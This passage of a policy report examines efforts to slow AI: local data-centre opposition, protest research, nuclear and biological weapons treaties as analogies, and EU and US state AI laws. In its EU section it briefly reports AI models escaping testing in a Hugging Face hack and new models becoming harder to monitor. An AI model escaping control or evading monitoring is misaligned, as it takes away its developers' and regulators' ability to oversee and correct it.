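The August order also left a large gap, because a data centre with its own power plant doesn't need a grid connection. On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to permits from the state's environmental agency, which cover air pollution and construction runoff. The agency still approved some of these permits. According to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, after two campaign groups pointed this out, the agency suspended the permits and made applicants file on paper.

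On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed stricter rules. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT was due to report its findings. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. The permit pause had lasted eight weeks. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium.

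### Less computing power, or the same amount elsewhere?

A cancelled project reduces total computing power only if somebody would have built it and nobody builds a replacement. Suppose developers cancel projects worth C, a share b of which would otherwise have gone ahead, and companies replace a share r of those elsewhere. The lasting reduction is then

C × b × (1 − r)

Heatmap's figure of 260 billion dollars can be used for C. Analysts at Bernstein consider only about 35 per cent of the planned American projects credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026). If that share also holds for the cancelled projects, residents stopped about 91 billion dollars' worth of credible projects. If companies replace three-quarters of that, the lasting loss is about 23 billion dollars. Nobody has measured r, so this is only an illustration,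 but it shows that the lasting loss can be much smaller than the headline figure.

For comparison, Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend more than 800 billion dollars on data centres and AI in 2026. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, while customers leased a record 13.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in North America in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to industry figures in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Some of those leases are for buildings that don't exist yet and could still meet opposition.

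Developers can move a project fairly cheaply at the stage when residents usually block it. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026) notes that most cancellations come during land purchase, zoning and planning, before construction begins. ABI Research expects most of the 70 gigawatts under construction in the United States to go ahead, and sees the main risk in the 276 gigawatts still in planning. It expects large training centres to move to federal land, remote sites with their own power, Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. President Trump has threatened to tax companies that build abroad, which could keep more of these centres in the United States.

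Opposition could still slow AI somewhat. The share of data centre capacity that is empty worldwide fell from 3.5 to 1.8 per cent in a year, so companies have little spare capacity to use while they look for another site. ABI Research expects construction to slow sharply from 2027. But residents have less influence over the training of the next few frontier models, because companies will train them in data centres that already exist or are nearly finished.

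### Polls, votes and priorities

In surveys, Americans favour caution about AI by wide margins. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In another survey that year, 64 per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published the second survey. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, so support for caution may have risen since.

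Opposition to data centres has grown. In August 2026, 75 per cent of Americans polled by Heatmap said they would oppose one near their home, whereas a year earlier respondents were about evenly split. In the November ballot measures, 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development, according to Capital B. These towns were probably more hostile to data centres than average, since citizens had started more than half of the measures.

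It is harder to tell how much voters care about AI itself. Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions* reports that 56 per cent of nearly 40,000 people surveyed after the midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But someone can call several issues major, and the question did not separate fear of superintelligence from anger about electricity bills. None of the local measures concerned whether companies should slow the training of AI. Respondents can also support a pause in a survey without giving anything up, and they might change their minds if a pause meant slower medical research or losing a lead over China.

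### Does protest change opinion and policy?

There is good evidence that large, peaceful protests can affect elections. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Andreas Madestam and colleagues, 2013) examines the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on 15 April 2009. Rain reduced attendance in some places, and there is no obvious reason it would otherwise have affected politics there a year later, so comparing rainy places with dry ones helps to isolate the effect of attendance. Republicans won more votes in 2010 where the weather had been dry, and members of Congress from those places voted more conservatively. The rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people across the country, far more than any AI march.

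Disruptive protest is riskier because it can reduce public support. Omar Wasow found in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) that peaceful Black-led protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. In six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff described protests of varying severity to volunteers. People supported a movement less when its protesters blocked traffic or damaged property, even though such actions attract attention.

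A radical group may still help a moderate one. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in further experiments that radical tactics by one faction increased support for a moderate faction with the same cause. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed Britons before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, though the survey can't rule out other explanations.

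By this logic, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look more reasonable, as long as the public can tell the groups apart. Even a link to violence could damage both groups. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence.

Harrison also estimated protest's effect on technologies besides GM crops. He thought protest had made Germany's phase-out of nuclear power 10 to 30 percentage points more likely, and the cancellation of SCoPEx, an experiment in reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, 30 to 60 points more likely. These figures are rough guesses, because he spent only a few hours on each case. They are also little help in judging how often protest fails, because he chose cases in which restraint had happened.

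### The case against the campaigns

One commenter on Harrison's research compared AI to the railways, which states considered too valuable to stop. The commenter also feared that politicians responding to public anger rather than scientists' reasons for concern would restrict useful AI and miss the dangerous kind. Harrison replied that campaigners had beaten powerful interests before, citing Germany's nuclear operators, who had stood to gain about 73 billion euros from a law extending the lives of their plants. This example weakens the comparison with railways, but the fear of misdirected rules is harder to answer, because anti-GM campaigners won strict rules with health claims that later evidence did not support.

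Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, makes the main case against data centre moratoria. In TechRadar's *AWS says 100 proposed AI data center bans will cause damage*, he warns that they could make America lose its lead in AI, with consequences lasting "generations". He also says that foreign governments are reportedly spreading misinformation to slow construction. That may be true, but people who live beside gas turbines have their own reason to object, which is the noise.

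Garman says that Amazon works with utilities to ensure that it pays for the power and infrastructure its data centres need. Several Senate Democrats, however, say that the industry as a whole doesn't cover the full cost of expanding the grid. If the Democrats are right, charging companies the full cost would address one of the residents' main complaints without a ban. Local refusal of data centres is also a poor way to address the risk of dangerous models, because it equally affects data centres used for video streaming and can push training to countries with weaker oversight.

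### Answering the five questions

The protest groups have not stopped any training run, so the questions about duration and cost don't yet apply to them. No frontier developer has joined the general pause the groups want. Any effect they have had is on how readily politicians discuss a pause, and nobody has separated that from the effect of the accidents and resignations of 2026.

Residents have blocked individual data centres, and some towns have banned large ones altogether. Amazon's promise in Loudoun is permanent, while the local measures last from six months to a decade or more. Protest has not stopped the places still willing to host data centres or the developers who can supply their own power. One willing place may be enough for a training centre, because users don't need to live near it.

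Many of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway. Latitude Media (2026) reports that 26 per cent of the data centres due to open in 2025 were late, and cites shortages of labour and equipment. Investors have also become more cautious. The effect of opposition is clearer in Loudoun, because Amazon had already paid a high price for the land and filed its plans before opponents made it give up the plans.

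Residents have kept opposing data centres even when offered money. By one campaign group's estimate, technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns on the November measures by about 100 to one, and lost nearly all of them. State politicians have been less firm. Texas resumed permits before its audit was finished. Hinojosa's moratorium would have to withstand pressure from an industry that plans to spend an estimated 638 billion dollars in the state over three years (Henderson, *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*).

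## State treaties on nuclear and biological weapons

A county can refuse a data centre, but it can't stop the next county from accepting one. States have the same problem with weapons, and they use treaties to deal with it because a government will give up a weapon more readily if it has some assurance that its enemies are doing the same. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons relies on inspectors for that assurance, while the 1972 convention banning biological weapons has none.

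### The nuclear bargain

In the early 1960s, American officials expected the bomb to spread quickly. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) quotes President Kennedy's prediction that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". The Soviet Union also worried about the bomb spreading, particularly to West Germany. The two superpowers led the drafting of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

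The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, these members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member may leave with three months' notice.

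Many states without nuclear weapons thought this unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The complaint still has force. The world's arsenals have shrunk from around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but SIPRI expects the total to start rising again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

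### Counting uranium and plutonium

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state has to enrich natural uranium in a specialised plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it chemically from the used fuel. Both routes take years and a lot of equipment, so a treaty can control the material instead of knowledge of how a bomb works.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks compliance. It measures nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly enough to make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the value as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium, counting only the fissile isotope. The agency uses these values to decide what to inspect and how often. The US Department of Energy assumes a more capable adversary and uses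 4 kilograms for plutonium, so even this threshold involves some judgement.

Inspectors then audit a plant much as an accountant would audit a warehouse. For a given period they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A result well above zero suggests that someone has removed material. But in a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has moved the material between visits. The IAEA (2015) reported more than 2,700 inspections and design checks worldwide in 2014, with more than 23,000 seals applied. This work cost about 163 million euros, far less than the weapons programmes it is meant to detect.

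For the first two decades, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites near the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement adopted in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020) still lists the difficulty of finding hidden facilities among the system's problems.

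Exporters provide a second barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on rules for sales. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) explains the spread of weapons by how suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the powers that block sales, interact. When suppliers compete for customers, a buyer can play them off against each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to prevent this, but Gheorghe warns that the conditions that let them do so may be eroding.

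The promise of civilian nuclear technology had mixed effects. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared reactors and training from 1953, probably accelerated proliferation but also produced much of the system for controlling it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civilian programme makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful, since the country has more to lose.

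### How many states tried, and how many stopped

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. Such counts are uncertain because historians have to infer the intentions of secretive governments, and the paper's co-publisher gives 16 programmes instead of 17.

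Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A tenth, South Africa, built a small arsenal in the 1980s and then dismantled it. Another six or seven, including Iraq and Libya, started programmes but never obtained a weapon. In the 1990s, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet warheads left on their territory, but they hadn't built them and Russia kept the launch codes.

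About two-thirds of the states that considered acquiring nuclear weapons never did, and far fewer states acquired them than Kennedy forecast. Most of the states that acquired them had begun their efforts before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

### Was it the treaty?

States that don't want nuclear weapons give up nothing by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so low proliferation among members is weak evidence that the treaty works. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful attempt to separate the treaty's effect from states' existing intentions is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given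 year, then compared similar countries inside and outside it. They put the annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If those chances stayed constant, about half of the non-members would start pursuing them within ten years, compared with about 11 per cent of the members.

That is a large difference, but the comparison depends on the researchers having measured everything that affects both a government's willingness to join and its desire for a bomb, and governments hide that desire. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that only a very strong hidden factor could reverse their result, though a weaker one could still have exaggerated the effect.

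Alliances are the main rival to treaties as an explanation for why some states have not built nuclear weapons. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies states by the threats they faced, their strength relative to their enemies and the protection they received from allies. Japan and West Germany could both have built a bomb, but the United States had promised to defend them. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s, when American troops were leaving. The United States threatened to withdraw its support altogether, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and later dropped the programme. The alliance mattered more than the treaty in South Korea's case, though the treaty gave the United States a definite commitment to demand and provided inspectors to check it.

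A guarantee depends on the guarantor's willingness to act. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine in writing that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Other governments will have noticed that the assurances did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine.

Cost only partly explains which countries built nuclear weapons. It discouraged some rich democracies, such as Sweden, but Pakistan and North Korea built them when they were very poor. Domestic politics mattered a lot in South America. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rival programmes after military rule ended in the 1980s, and set up mutual inspections in 1991, several years before either joined the NPT. South Africa also dismantled its bombs before it joined the treaty.

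The treaty therefore did not cause some of the best-known reversals. It probably did more to stop governments from starting weapons programs, and to make it harder for them to change their minds later. A new leader who wants a bomb has to deceive inspectors or expel them, and either gives other states a warning and a legal reason to impose penalties.

### States that cheated, left or never joined

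According to Bunk, an American history site, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had active weapons programmes and stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it took effect. India, Israel and Pakistan still have not joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the IAEA inspects only specified items in these three countries, so it cannot draw conclusions about the rest of their programmes.

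Iraq and Libya joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and cheated. War and then intrusive UN inspections ended Iraq's programme in the 1990s, and Libya gave up its own in 2003 after years of sanctions and the seizure of a shipment of enrichment parts. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium samples did not match its account of how much it had made. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no other country has left, and none has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty's safeguards. That record is impressive, but North Korea's weapons programme did use fuel from a reactor it had operated as a member. Inspectors gave a warning about ten years before the withdrawal, but other governments could not agree on a penalty severe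 enough to deter North Korea.

Iran is now the hardest case. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That is more than ten significant quantities by the IAEA's measure, though Iran would need to enrich it further for a typical weapon. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Since then, Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites or told them what happened to the uranium. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* adds that the agency doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material.

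In November 2026 the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency's board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. But Russia and China can veto action there, and Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that they joined Iran in saying inspections could fully resume only after attacks and threats ended. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but because of it inspectors no longer know where the most dangerous material is.

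The dispute also divided the treaty's members at their five-yearly review in May 2026, where they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran, while Iran wanted the text to condemn the attacks. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". However, the members' obligations remain in force, and none has followed North Korea in withdrawing.

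### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable, and the country already had nuclear weapons. Britain had given up its programme in the 1950s. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons.

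Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. This wording covers agents nobody has thought of yet, but it also makes legality depend on purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another may ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they thought they were giving up little and that no one would bother to cheat over a weapon with no military value.

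### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. Around the time it signed the convention, its leaders expanded their programme and put much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. By the 1980s tens of thousands of people worked on turning several deadly diseases into weapons. Soviet officials seem to have assumed, wrongly, that the Americans were cheating too, and the convention gave them no way to check.

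The first public sign came in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Matthew Meselson and colleagues, 1994) settled the matter by mapping where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

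Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private because they did not want to endanger his reforms. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with the two countries. The visits stopped within a few years, and none reached Russia's military biological laboratories. The US State Department has since accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

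The programme ran for most of two decades before a defector exposed it, and the state that had broken the treaty suffered no serious penalty. Members of the NPT have also cheated, but none is known to have hidden anything this large for so long.

### Why the verification talks failed

The Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded many governments that the convention needed a way to check compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

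American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a state could clean a laboratory or move the work before inspectors arrived. They also feared that visits would expose secrets about defence research and commercial drugs. Supporters answered that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. It is hard to tell which side was right about small, well-hidden laboratories, but the Soviet programme needed large buildings, and inspectors could have noticed that a vaccine institute had far more equipment than it needed for the few vaccines it made.

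The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also weakens the American case. Chemical plants have civilian uses and trade secrets too, yet inspectors visit them regularly, and by 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined, so inspection does not guarantee compliance, but the convention showed that states can negotiate inspections for an industry that sells ordinary products. In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a new working group whose subjects include verification.

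### What made the difference

Nuclear inspectors can track a scarce material, but a biologist can grow a large culture from a tiny sample in days, so an audit of laboratory stocks would reveal very little. Nuclear facilities are also easier to identify. Satellites can spot a reactor, and enrichment leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, whereas a fermenter used to make a biological weapon looks like one used to make a vaccine.

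These physical differences made verification harder in biology, but governments also put less effort into it. They pay the IAEA well over 100 million euros a year for inspections, while the biological convention has a support office with a handful of staff. The superpowers used arms sales, alliances and sanctions to pressure other countries over nuclear weapons. No comparable power could punish the Soviet Union for its biological weapons, and after 1991 Western governments needed Russia's help to secure the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

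Penalties for nuclear proliferation have been inconsistent too. They worked best against states that depended on the power imposing them, such as South Korea. They worked worst against North Korea, which had few ties to lose and whose neighbour China did not want it to collapse.

### What the treaties stopped, and at what cost

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, but the five recognised nuclear powers kept and improved their own weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for all its members but allows defensive research. One of its three sponsors violated it for at least the first 17 years.

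Four nuclear-armed states are outside the NPT. Each adds to the risk of nuclear war and gives its neighbours a reason to want nuclear weapons, as India did for Pakistan. But restraint by other states is still beneficial when a new state acquires them. The most dangerous holdout from the biological convention's ban was a state that had joined the convention. Among those that have not joined, Israel has never signed, and Egypt has signed but not ratified.

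Without the NPT there would probably be more nuclear states today, though alliances would have restrained many of the most likely candidates. I trust the direction of the effect Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate more than their exact numbers.

The biological convention's effect is more doubtful. Britain and the United States had already given up their programmes, and most members had never had one. The convention helped to make the weapons shameful, and no government now admits to having them, as some did in the 1960s. But the Soviet Union and Iraq developed them anyway.

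South Korea has kept to the NPT even though North Korea threatens it with nuclear weapons, which is a real sacrifice. North Korea left the treaty when it became inconvenient. The Soviet government was apparently unwilling to sacrifice anything for the Biological Weapons Convention, and for years it kept its weapons while benefiting from the treaty's good name.

### How far the nuclear analogy carries over to AI

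*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", an idea OpenAI's leaders promoted in 2023. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, and governments disagree about the danger in a way they did not after Hiroshima.

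Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed plans, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't address the critics' main worry that governments might copy an institution that cannot control AI. Examining each of the three features that made nuclear control work helps address that worry.

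Advanced chips are the closest match to uranium, since few companies make them and governments already restrict their export. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights, which anyone can then copy. Counting chips would also have the same weakness as compute caps. Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but an AI inspectorate would have to lower its significant quantity whenever methods improved, and would then have more to inspect.

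Large data centres are visible from the air, but the work done inside them is not, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve an ordinary one. In this respect a data centre is more like a vaccine plant than an enrichment plant. Hatz describes a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker as a counterpoint to the sceptics. Baker thinks verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear arms if it focuses on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

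The analogy between arms treaties and an AI treaty is weakest on penalties. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, the NPT became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep others out. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could see an AI treaty written by the current leaders in AI the same way. The United States and China have also not yet agreed on a danger that would make them jointly punish a third country, let alone each other.

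Hendrycks and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, suggest that rival powers could instead deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Iran's missing uranium is a warning that such threats can undermine inspection, because a state that expects an attack has good reason to hide its facilities and keep inspectors away.

Vermeer offers a sensible way to choose between precedents. If dangerous AI needs large resources and physical assets that outsiders can monitor, something like the nuclear system could suit it. If it becomes dangerous and widely accessible, the governance of genetic engineering would be a better guide. Today's frontier models fit the first description fairly well, because few companies can afford to train them. Once somebody publishes the weights, or a cheaper method gives many people the same capability, an AI treaty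 would face the same problems as the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments that want nuclear-style controls therefore have limited time to build them.

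## Laws and export controls on AI

Nuclear inspectors track the material needed to build a weapon, but most AI laws apply much later in development. They require companies to test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents, and the European Union can also take a model off the market. No AI statute in force in Europe or the United States gives an official the power to stop a training run. American limits on chip exports come closest to the nuclear approach, but they apply to foreign buyers and don't restrict what American developers train.

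### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law covers both specific uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, and general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document how it works, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

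Developers have heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires them to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Publishing the weights under an open licence doesn't remove these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Companies that haven't signed must show their compliance another way.

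These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, examine a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

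The strongest power is in *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores the request risks a fine, so the Commission can keep a model away from European customers. It has little control over training, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

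The Act's main duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring have been delayed until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The Act already bans some practices, including certain kinds of biometric surveillance. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

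### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

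The Hugging Face hack raised a harder legal question, because OpenAI was still testing the models responsible. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt the Act covers such incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it mentions risks that stem from a model's development. But on the official's reading, the Commission could act after an escape but couldn't inspect the test beforehand.

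On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The officials asked how many incidents had happened and which of them had happened in Europe. They also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

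The Commission was still gathering information in late November and had announced no fine or withdrawal. Uuk describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to removing models from the market. Its signatories, including Stuart Russell, also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare, such as how much computing power they use. The most demanding duties currently depend largely on the companies' own statements.

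### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, the first, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All three laws impose the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Maximum penalty | In force | Power to block training or release |
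|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model before release; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar framework and reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar framework and reports; incidents within 72 hours; yearly independent audit | $1 million, then up to $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | None |

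California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours for critical incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law also protects whistleblowers (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). From 2027 the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries of critical incidents, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

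The Illinois audit has no equivalent in the other two laws, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The developer must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years. A copy or summary of the findings is also meant for the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

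Those two bodies oversee the law together, though only the attorney general can seek penalties. Large developers must also send the state a confidential risk assessment every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

California added two laws on AI auditing in 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Both laws cover who may audit and how, but neither gives auditors a veto. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

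Legislators in two of the states had wanted to go further. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but it was dropped when the governor negotiated the final text. The laws that both states enacted mainly require developers to disclose information.

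The fines are small for the largest companies. A penalty of 3 million dollars is 0.6 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the threshold, but 0.006 per cent for one that earns 50 billion. Publicity, lawsuits and whistleblowers probably give the largest companies more reason to comply. But the laws reach widely, covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

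### Controlling the chips

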